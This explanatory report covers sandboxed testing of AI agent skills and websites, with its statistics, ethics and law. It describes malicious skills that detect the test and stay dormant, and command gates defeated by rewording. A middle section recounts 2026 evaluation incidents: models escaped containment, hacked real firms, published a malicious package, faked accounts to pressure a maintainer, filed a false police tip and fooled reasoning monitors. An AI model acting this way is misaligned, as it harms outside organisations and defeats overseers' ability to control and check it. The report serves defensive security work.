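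The 157 skills confirmed as malicious are 0.16 percent of the collection, which is a lower bound on the true share. If every skill with a dormant trigger were malicious, the share would be about 4 percent. The researchers also ran only a small sample of the 94,093 skills that static analysis had passed. A single publisher produced 85 of the 157, so the rate depends heavily on one campaign.

### Running skills without picking out the suspicious ones

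Pandey and colleagues ran all but three of their 6,309 marketplace listings, whether or not they looked suspicious. A language model also read every package. The system rated 206 listings malicious and 132 suspicious, together 5.4 percent of the total. These ratings came from a model, and people had not finished reviewing the flagged listings. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were tools for attacking computer systems, which may have legitimate users.

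Reading and running rarely flagged the same listings. Of the 336 listings flagged as threats, reading alone flagged 292, running alone flagged 33, and both flagged 11, so running added little here.

The study also shows how little one session covers. Half the listings could reach a shell, the program that runs an agent's commands, but the team recorded only 518, about one in twelve, using one. One group of skills included a setup script that would permanently change the agent's settings. Nothing else in those skills mentioned the script, so the agent never ran it.

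Even the 518 may reflect the agent's habits more than the skills. Most listings were run once, with no control run. A smaller group did have control runs, and in all of those the agent used a shell and read its environment settings without any skill. Exactly 518 listings were also recorded reading environment settings, so both counts may come mostly from that group. To remove the agent's own activity, the researchers ignored any program or tool that appeared in at least half of all listings, but the agent's less common habits would still look like the skill's activity.

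When the team rescanned 89 listings, 84 percent got the same verdict. Most of those that changed were already close to a threshold, but two went from harmless to flagged.

The best evidence for the harmless verdicts is that reviewers read every file in 140 randomly chosen listings the system had rated harmless and found no missed threat. With a sample of that size, up to 2.1 percent of the listings rated harmless could still contain a threat. The check also tested reading and running together, so it doesn't show what a clean run is worth by itself. Metano Labs, where three of the researchers work, built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it.

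### Working out the risk

Bayes' rule shows how a test result should change the estimated chance that a skill is malicious. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

**P(malicious, given an alarm) = dp ÷ [dp + f(1 − p)]**

**P(malicious, given a clean run) = (1 − d)p ÷ [(1 − d)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)]**

SkillDetonate detected 87 percent of published malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless ones. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 540, or 5.4 percent, are malicious. At those rates, the scout would catch 470 malicious skills and miss 70. It would also wrongly flag 189 of the 9,460 harmless skills and clear the other 9,271. Of the 659 flagged skills, 71 percent would be malicious, compared with 0.75 percent of the 9,341 cleared ones.

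Now suppose that only 0.16 percent, or 16 skills, are malicious. With the same accuracy, the scout catches 14 of them and misses two, but it raises about 200 false alarms. After an alarm, the chance that the skill is malicious is now only 6.5 percent. After a clean run, that chance is 0.02 percent, mostly because malicious skills were so rare to begin with.

Finally, suppose that half of the malicious skills detect the scout and do nothing. At the 5.4 percent rate, 270 skills go unnoticed this way. The scout misses another 35 of the remaining 270, so 305 malicious skills now get a clean report.

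| Share of skills that are malicious | Do half of them recognise the scout? | Chance that a skill is malicious after an alarm | Chance after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | No | 71% | 0.75% |
| 5.4% | Yes | 55% | 3.2% |
| 0.16% | No | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 0.16% | Yes | 3.4% | 0.09% |

A clean run divides the odds that a skill is malicious by about 7.5 if no skill recognises the scout, but by only 1.7 if half of the malicious skills do.

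A risk of 0.75 percent may be acceptable for one skill, but the total risk grows with each skill installed. If a company installs 50 skills that each have a clean report, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 31 percent, assuming the risks are independent. At the lower base rate, the chance would be about 1 percent.

### How far to trust these figures

The inputs come from different samples, so the results are an illustration, not a forecast for any marketplace. The 87 percent comes from published malicious skills. Guo and colleagues point out that the collection has no matching set of harmless published skills, so it can't supply a false-positive rate. The 2 percent comes from only 150 tests on an artificial benchmark, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to almost 6 percent. That range alone would put the 71 percent figure anywhere from just under half to over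 nine-tenths.

In one test, the full system that Truong-Le and colleagues built had a detection rate of 85 percent and a false-positive rate of 8 percent. At a base rate of 5.4 percent, only 37 percent of its alarms would be right, but a clean result would leave a risk of about 0.9 percent. The false-positive rate strongly affects the value of an alarm but matters much less for a clean run, whose value depends mainly on the detection rate and the base rate.

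The base rate is the least certain input. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills without running them and confirmed 131 as malicious, or about 0.1 percent. That is a lower bound, because they set their detector to raise few alarms. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills, and 121 remained in dispute, so even experts who read the whole skill often can't agree on what counts as malicious.

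Automatic scanners disagree even more. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. All five flagged only 33 skills, or 0.12 percent, while at least one scanner flagged 19 percent. An operator could reach very different conclusions about the same scout depending on which figure they used as the base rate.

The base rate also depends on which skills the operator tests. At least 3.7 percent of the candidates that Liu and colleagues had picked out by static analysis were malicious. With SkillDetonate's error rates, an alarm about one of these candidates would be right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 6.5 percent for the whole collection. But harmless skills that look suspicious probably also cause more false alarms. If all 605 unconfirmed alarms in Liu and colleagues' study were false, the false-alarm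 rate there was about 15 percent, far above SkillDetonate's 2 percent.

### The main gate or one filter

Ji and colleagues conclude that running skills should be the main defence and static scanning a quick first check, because the disguises that got past Cisco's scanner hardly affected SkillDetonate. This is a good reason to run skills as well as read them, but not to give a skill full access to the user's machine after a clean run. Ji and colleagues accept that no sandbox can guarantee to reveal every harmful behaviour.

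The alternative is to use scouts as one filter and to limit what agents can do, so that the attacks scouts miss cause less harm. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes prompt injection as a risk that no product can fully remove. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the agency wants developers to put fixed limits on what a model can do, instead of only trying to keep malicious text away from it. It also recommends giving a program no more access than it needs (least privilege).

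Taneja and Weber add that a harmless skill may still do something the operator forbids. They examined 66,192 versions of skills from the marketplace ClawHub, where three scanners and a language model check each one. They found 705 skills, 506 of them from one publisher, that passed every check but told the agent to download a script and run it immediately. In a sample of 100, they judged 92 to be correctly identified, and none of the 92 showed any sign of malicious intent. A small start-up might allow such a step and a bank might prohibit it, so no test of the skill alone can determine whether it is acceptable to a particular operator.

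Data from Pandey and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their system judged 1,306 listings harmless even though it rated the access they involved as a high or critical risk. It judged only 315 listings at those two risk levels malicious or suspicious. A scout that always judged malice correctly could still clear the 1,306 listings judged harmless, and an attacker who later took over one of them would gain its access.

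Scouting lowers the chance of installing a malicious skill, while limits on authority lower the damage it can do. Suppose such a skill would cost a company $1 million with full access, but only $10,000 if it could reach a single folder. At a base rate of 5.4 percent, the average loss per installed skill would be:

| Protection | No skill recognises the scout | Half of the malicious skills do |
|---|---|---|
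| None | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| Scout only | $7,500 | $32,000 |
| Limits only | $540 | $540 |
| Both | $75 | $320 |

The dollar amounts are invented, and different amounts could make the scout look more valuable than the limits. But the limits work equally well whether or not the skill recognises the scout, which is their main advantage against a capable attacker.

Limits can fail too, because some tasks need dangerous access. A tool that must send email, for example, can send it to the wrong person. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which makes a gate that checks an agent's commands. Before a command runs, the gate sorts it into one of 33 types and checks it against the operator's rules. They tested the gate with 53 skills that ClawHub had cleared but whose documentation included an action that the gate always restricts. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of the skills, and the gate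 stopped it every time.

The gate did much worse on commands that the researchers reworded without changing their effect. It recognised an average of 52 percent of these across eight ways of rewording, and none of the three cases that split one action across several commands. It also runs on the same machine as the agent, which could switch it off. It can't prevent harm that involves no command, such as bad advice to the user. Taneja and Weber add that people tend to turn off a gate that asks for permission too often.

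A scout can help set the limits. In a separate experiment, an agent followed the documentation of 39 skills and ran 144 commands. Fifty of these, about a third, were of a type that appeared in none of the code examples in the skill's documentation, so an operator who wrote the rules from the documentation alone would not have anticipated them. A scout's log shows which files, programs and addresses the skill used, though it may leave out some that the skill needs only occasionally.

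The evidence fits the second approach better. If a control run confirms an alarm, the operator has good reason to reject the skill. A clean run is a reason to install the skill with only the access its task requires, and the operator can save closer review for the most dangerous combinations of access. Pandey and colleagues found 628 listings, about one in ten, that could read private data, take in untrusted text and send information out. They consider that few enough for people to review by hand.

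## Who is deceived and who may be harmed

Fake data and limited access protect the company that sends a scout, but not the people who wrote the skill, run the website or maintain the server being tested. An operator who misleads everyone under inspection mostly misleads honest people, since about 95 percent of skills are harmless even at the higher of the two base rates used above.

### Passwords, names and people

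A fake password in a sandbox is the mildest deception because it affects only programs that look for passwords, which a legitimate document formatter never does. Some legitimate programs do need credentials, though, and a client for an online service might pick up a fake access token and send the service a false login attempt. One failed login does almost no harm, but thousands could look like an attack, so it is better to test with a stand-in for the service.

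A scout that declares a false identity gives the same false name to every site it visits, whether the owner is a criminal or someone running an honest recipe site. It may also harm the company whose name it borrows. If a scout calls itself ChatGPT-User and behaves badly, the site's owner may blame OpenAI.

A scout can also pose as a person. It might open an account in an invented name, ask a seller for references, or email a tool server's developer to see whether the answers make sense. Someone then believes the message and spends time replying.

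| Deception | Intended target | Others it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Fake password in a sandbox | A program that steals passwords | A service that receives the false password from an honest program |
| False name in a web request | A site that attacks agents | Every honest site the scout visits, and the company whose name it uses |
| Invented person | A dishonest seller or developer | Honest staff and volunteers who reply |

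### The argument for deceiving

The case for deception rests on three premises, each partly true: attackers have no right to be told about a test, telling them would spoil it, and the test prevents more harm than it causes.

Someone who writes a skill to steal passwords has little reason to complain that the password was fake. But the operator finds out who is an attacker only by running the test, if at all, so this argument can't justify deceiving everyone beforehand. It is a good defence of decoys, which mainly deceive the programs that try to take them, but not of false names and invented people, which deceive honest and dishonest owners alike.

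The operator can disclose that it tests with decoys without saying which password is fake. Revealing that detail would spoil some tests, because a skill's author could write the script to ignore the fake password. A marketplace could state in its terms that it runs every skill in a sandbox with decoys, and authors who objected could publish elsewhere. This would give attackers more reason to look for signs of a sandbox. The operator has no such agreement with an unfamiliar website, but it can still tell the site's owner about the test afterwards.

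A stolen customer database does far more harm than the use of a few seconds of a stranger's server time. But the operator who compares these harms also gets most of the benefit of sending a scout, while other people bear the burden. Small burdens can also add up. If 1,000 companies each sent a scout to ask the same volunteer developer a question that took ten minutes to answer, the developer would lose about 167 hours, or four working weeks.

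False alarms also harm honest developers. Sharing scouting results would help more people, but in the example with 0.16 percent malicious skills, only 6.5 percent of alarms were right, so an operator who published every alarm would mostly be making false accusations.

### The Menlo Report

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, is the best-known ethical guide for research on computer networks. It adapts the principles of the 1979 Belmont Report, written for medical and behavioural research, and adds one more. Its four principles are:

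- **Respect for Persons:** seek people's informed consent, and consider those whom the research affects even if they aren't its subjects.
- **Beneficence:** assess the likely harms and benefits, and keep the harms as small as possible.
- **Justice:** share the burdens and benefits fairly.
- **Respect for Law and Public Interest:** check what the law requires, be open about methods and results, and accept responsibility for them.

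The Belmont tradition allows some research without full consent, typically when the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the researchers explain the study to participants afterwards where appropriate. A long correspondence between an invented customer and a real developer fits these conditions much less well than a fake password in a sandbox, which fits them easily.

Padilla cites the Menlo Report to defend testing 414 live tool servers without their owners' consent. Under Respect for Persons, he notes that anyone could reach the servers without logging in and that he kept no personal data. That limits the intrusion, but leaving a server open doesn't mean its owner has agreed to a test. His case under Beneficence is stronger, because he limited the number of simultaneous connections and stopped once he had shown that a flaw existed. When he found a way to make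 one server's database return extra records, he judged success by the size of the reply and didn't read the records.

Padilla names only three of the four principles and omits Justice, arguably the hardest for him to satisfy. Most of the servers' authors were individual developers, and many had no contact address for security problems. They had to deal with his findings whether or not they had time. Some fixed the flaw within a day, while others didn't respond for weeks. Still, Padilla reported what he found and gave maintainers 90 days before publishing, so they and their users got something in return. They get no such benefit from a company whose scout finds a flaw if the company just chooses a different server without reporting the flaw.

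Chen and colleagues deceived more people but imposed less on them. Their PARALLAX study sent requests to thousands of sites under the names of other organisations' crawlers. It did not identify the requests as research, because a label would have changed the responses. They defend this as established practice in studies of cloaking. Custom is a weak justification, but the burden on each site was small, since the study sent it at most one request every two seconds and never logged in or bypassed an access control. They also promise to notify affected sites and agent operators at least 90 days before releasing their data.

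The Menlo Report is written for researchers, who usually have an ethics board. A company that sends out scouts usually doesn't have one, so perhaps nobody outside the security team will ask whether a deception is necessary.

### The Linux patches

An ethics board doesn't always settle whether deceiving people in a test is acceptable. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip a security flaw into Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. They used invented names to email small patches to the maintainers, the programmers who review proposed changes. The patches appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced new ones. A leading security conference accepted their paper on the experiment, which they called a test of "hypocrite commits", for 2021.

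The researchers said they had told the maintainers about each flaw before anyone could add it to Linux, and had supplied a correct patch instead. They hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. They also saw themselves as studying the review process and not the reviewers. After the experiment, the university's ethics board agreed that this wasn't research on human subjects.

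The maintainers disagreed. In April 2021, another member of the research group sent them patches that seemed to do nothing useful. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, took the patches for another experiment. He objected that the community hadn't agreed to be experimented on and announced that it would reject the university's contributions. The sender replied that the patches came from a new bug-finding tool and weren't a test.

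The university's computer science department suspended the research and promised to investigate how it had been approved. Within days, the researchers apologised for studying the community without its knowledge or permission, and for wasting its effort. They withdrew the paper. Maintainers then reviewed more than 400 earlier contributions from the university and found most of them sound.

The researchers had a real reason for secrecy, but they could have asked permission from a senior figure in the project who wouldn't be reviewing the patches, much as a security team gets management's approval before sending staff fake phishing emails. The deception also caused a harm that is easy to overlook when comparing harms. It made the maintainers doubt honest work from the same university, and checking that work took far more effort than reviewing the original patches.

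Running a downloaded skill in a sandbox is different, because it requires nothing from the skill's author. A scout that poses as a customer or a contributor is much closer to the Linux case. If an operator needs such a test, someone with authority at the business or project being tested should know about it.

### Disguise on the web

Website owners have good reasons to want to know who is visiting. Automated visitors use up server capacity, and a publisher may be willing to serve readers but not companies that collect text to train AI models. Some owners want payment, and in the PARALLAX test, 3.9 percent of the refusals sent to visitors using AI names were requests for a fee. A scout that identifies itself as Chrome prevents the owner from deciding whether to serve, refuse or charge it as an AI agent.

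Honest agents can also be treated unfairly, since about one in five popular sites refused a visitor that declared an AI name. Chen and colleagues point out that large AI companies can easily declare an identity, because sites can check their published network addresses. This is hard for everyone else, including people who build agents with free software.

In August 2025, the web infrastructure company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its web crawlers. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity was reading their sites even though they had blocked its declared crawlers. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine listed, told all crawlers to stay away, and then asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's answers contained details from the pages. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked the declared crawler, Perplexity sent another that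 posed as Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare estimated this disguised traffic at three to six million requests a day and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

Perplexity called the accusation a publicity stunt. It said that Cloudflare had confused Perplexity's traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers for automated programs, and that Perplexity used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that an assistant that opens a page because a user has asked about it isn't a crawler, since it acts for the user and doesn't store the page to train a model.

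Both companies had something to gain, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots and charging them for access. Perplexity's reply casts doubt on the size of the disguised traffic, but it doesn't fully explain how its service could describe the blocked test sites. Perplexity's argument about user requests might justify ignoring a rule written for crawlers, but not pretending to be Chrome, because an assistant can make the same request under its own name. A scout that returns disguised as Chrome after a site has refused it does what Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing.

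(Cloudflare's own test was also a deception, as it set up decoy sites to see who would read them. Like a fake password, they could catch only a visitor that ignored the instruction to stay away.)

### Signed identity

The remedy that Chen and colleagues favour is a digital signature on each request. An internet standards group was still drafting a format for this in September 2026. In outline, it works like this:

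1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at its own web address.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers the name of the site and expires after a short time.
3. The site looks up the public key and checks the signature. A program that has only copied the agent's name can't produce a valid one.

A small company could prove its identity by signing its agents' requests, without owning a block of network addresses. This could also avoid most of the ethical problem with scouts. If the company uses the same key for its scout and its deployed agent, both truthfully identify themselves as the company's agents, but the signature doesn't show which one is the scout.

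This works less well for a commercial testing service. If it signs in its own name, a hostile site can recognise it and behave well. Signing also lets site owners who want no AI agents refuse them more reliably.

### Models that left their tests in 2026

A false name does most site owners very little harm, but an agent with a live connection can do them much more. The operator can't always cut that connection, because some attacks need an outside server and a scout can't inspect a website without visiting it.

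Several AI developers discovered in 2026 what can happen when containment fails. The agents involved were undergoing capability evaluations, not scouting, but like scouts they were recorded and had no access to their owners' important systems.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, which that review had missed.

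All four began as "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. The model obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

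In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installed new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. The scanner did much the same job as a scout, but it wasn't expendable, because it held real credentials.

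In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the models' tendency to act as intended. After a longer investigation, it changed its assessment in September, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

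The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This was much like the Minnesota experiment, except that no researcher had decided to do it. AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

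Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

These models had instructions to break into something and ran without some of the safeguards that companies add to released products. A scout normally does ordinary work with its safeguards on. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use.

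A less dramatic case is more relevant to scouting. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled out a form saying it might have information about one of the cases.

The site's records show the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned about it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, more than eleven weeks later. In a statement, the police pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. The agent had done what a scout does, testing an unfamiliar website by using it, and hadn't hacked anything.

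Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

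### Expendable to its owner

The 2026 incidents show that an agent can be expendable to its owner and still harm other people. Anthropic's test machines had no access to the company's customer data, but the agents stole other organisations' data.

Recording also didn't protect the victims, because nobody read the records in time. The January break-in went unnoticed until August. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about the first three incidents had detected anything. A scout's operator therefore needs monitoring that can stop a harmful action as it happens, and a plan for telling outsiders if the monitoring fails to stop one.

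That monitoring shouldn't depend on the agent's explanation of what it is doing. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions during the run reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

The model's belief that it is in a simulation is a particular problem for scouts, because their operators surround them with fake things. A scout that notices a fake password and an invented company might conclude that the rest of the internet is fake too. The operator can reduce this risk by telling the scout that everything outside the sandbox is real and naming the systems it must leave alone. This also makes the test more realistic, because the deployed agent will work with real systems.

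Honest instructions may not be enough. In simulated versions of the AISI test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. The operator therefore has to enforce limits from outside the agent, and each choice of limits gives up some realism:

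| Connection | What the scout may miss | Who could still be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| None, with stand-ins for outside services | Attacks that need a real outside server | Nobody outside, if the isolation works |
| Reading approved sites only | Attacks that follow a login, form or purchase | Site owners, mainly through extra traffic |
| Unrestricted | The least | Anyone the scout can reach |

Isolation can fail, as it did for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic says that checking every possible route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped it find its mistake sooner. Since the incidents, AISI has stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

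For most websites, the best compromise is probably to let the scout read pages and fill in forms, but have separate software block anything it tries to submit. That would have stopped the false tip. Telling the agent to stop before submitting is less reliable. In another of Anthropic's cases, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first.

If submissions are blocked, the scout never sees what a site does with a completed form. To test that safely, the operator can ask the site's owner for a test account, but then the owner knows that the site will be tested.

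## What the law allows

Most computer crime laws depend on permission, so the safest arrangement legally is a test account that the site's owner has agreed to. Scouts usually go where nobody has given explicit permission. The legal risk then depends on what the scout does and where, and is lowest if the scout never leaves its operator's machine.

### Running a package on one's own machine

Anti-hacking laws punish people who access a computer without permission from someone entitled to give it. A company that runs a skill or a local tool server in its own sandbox doesn't need anyone else's permission to use the machine.

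Copyright is the other possible obstacle, since the package's author usually owns the code. The EU's Software Directive (2009/24/EC) lets anyone entitled to use a program observe, study and test it while running it, to understand the ideas behind it. A licence can't remove this right, and British law has the same rule. US law has no equally direct rule, but open-source licences permit testing. Breaking a technical lock on a program can violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, but there is an exemption for good-faith security research, which the Librarian of Congress renewed in October 2024 for three years.

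A rented cloud machine belongs to the cloud company, whose terms may restrict running malware. If the package contacts other people's computers from the sandbox, the operator can't rely on owning the machine to justify that contact.

### Public pages and "without authorization"

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Victims can also sue, but *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that they must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which one ordinary page visit is very unlikely to cause.

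In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court ruled that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because the CFAA covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not misusing parts that are open. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it did not decide whether only a technical barrier can close the gate or whether a contract can too.

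LinkedIn told the company hiQ to stop collecting information from public LinkedIn profiles and tried to block its software. In hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that collecting public data probably wasn't access "without authorization", because viewing a page open to everyone requires no authorization. The ruling came at a preliminary stage and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Still, a scout that only reads public pages runs little risk under the CFAA.

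### Ignoring a site's terms

Although hiQ won on the CFAA, a district court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Ropes & Gray. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

A site's terms bind only visitors who have agreed to them. American courts usually enforce terms that a visitor had to accept with a click, but a link at the bottom of a page may not be enough. In Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms that a customer had never been clearly asked to accept. It can also matter whether the visitor is logged in. In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), a California district court found that the terms of Facebook and Instagram didn't prohibit a company from collecting public data while logged out.

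A scout can also agree to terms for its operator. Under the E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if software formed it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A company whose scout clicks "I agree" may therefore have made a contract that nobody there has read. To avoid this, the operator can block such clicks or have a person review the terms first.

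European website owners can also restrict visitors by contract. In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they could do this even if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protected their data. A robots.txt file states the owner's wishes but doesn't require the visitor to agree to anything, so ignoring one is weaker grounds for a contract claim. The owner could still use the file as evidence that the visitor knew it was unwelcome.

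### Disguising an agent: Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading US case on a disguised agent concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which includes an optional assistant that can shop for its user. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop what was described in the letter as covert intrusion into Amazon's store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued days later, alleging that Perplexity had disguised automated activity as human browsing (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Perplexity had declined to make the assistant identify itself by a name that Amazon could recognise and block.

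Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes how Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026, barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. She relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had given permission. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during Perplexity's appeal.

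On August 4, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Its reasoning depended on which computers had communicated:

1. The user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to click.
4. The browser, on the user's own computer, sends the request to Amazon.

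Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court called Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It rejected Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law for the same reason. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary users of AI browsers into criminals.

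The ruling doesn't establish that disguise is lawful. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws and noted that Amazon could still enforce its terms against users.

The ruling mainly helps the developers of agent software. A company that sends a scout is in the position of the user and would still have to show that its access was authorized. A commercial testing service may face more legal risk than Perplexity, because its own servers would probably contact the site directly. Ropes & Gray suggests that a court might treat that arrangement differently.

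The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had argued in a brief that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage public-interest journalism and research (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). Scouts use automated tools similar to those of journalists and researchers, although most scouts work for a company's private benefit.

On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. This accusation could matter if it concerns how the assistant communicates,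 since the August ruling depended on that.

If a site refuses a scout and the scout returns identifying itself as "Chrome", the CFAA risk is probably still low for public pages, because hiQ also continued after LinkedIn tried to block it. The risk is much higher behind a login. Courts have said little about agents that identify themselves by another company's name, and doing so could also lead to a dispute with that company.

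### Logging in with an invented account

An invented account raises a harder question than a false browser name, because the scout uses it to get past a login. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that breaking the terms wouldn't violate the CFAA and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced a threat of prosecution under it. Other courts may follow the decision but don't have to.

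The Justice Department took a similar position in May 2022, when it changed its policy on CFAA prosecutions. Under the new policy, federal prosecutors shouldn't charge someone just for breaking a website's terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites. But if the owner clearly withdraws permission in writing and the visitor understands this, prosecutors may treat later access as unauthorized.

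The site's owner can still sue for breach of contract, as LinkedIn did over hiQ's fake profiles. Creating an account usually involves clicking to accept the terms, so the scout's operator can't easily claim that it never agreed to them. Inventing a customer at a bank is riskier still, because banks have to verify their customers' identities and separate laws punish false statements made to obtain money or credit.

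### Probing someone else's server

A scout that calls a public server's tools in the ordinary way is much like a visitor to a public page. Searching for weaknesses is riskier, even on a server without a login. If a tester sends a crafted argument that makes the server return another customer's records, the server's owner can argue that the tester went around a closed gate. Padilla's live tests included similar cases. Under the CFAA, the owner's loss can include the reasonable cost of investigating, so the loss from a puzzling probe might exceed $5,000 even if the probe damages nothing.

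The Justice Department's 2022 policy offers some protection here. Prosecutors should decline to charge someone whose conduct and intention were limited to good-faith security research. To qualify:

- The person accesses the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw.
- The person works in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public.
- The person uses the results mainly to make that type of product or service, or its users, safer.

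Someone who looks for flaws in order to demand money from the owner doesn't qualify. A company that finds a flaw, rejects the server and tells nobody might struggle to meet the third condition.

The policy also covers only federal prosecutors' decisions under the CFAA. It doesn't prevent the server's owner from suing, or a state or foreign government from prosecuting. A defendant can't enforce the policy in court, and the department can change it without Congress's approval.

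### What company safe harbours promise

Some companies publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. It typically authorizes certain tests, sets aside conflicting terms of service, and gives instructions for reporting flaws. The company may also offer to tell a court or a third party that it authorized the research.

Since 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has required most civilian federal agencies to publish a similar policy and to promise not to pursue legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow it.

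A safe harbour binds only the organisation that makes the promise, not prosecutors, the organisation's customers or its cloud provider. But it can also help in a criminal case, because access the owner has permitted isn't "without authorization".

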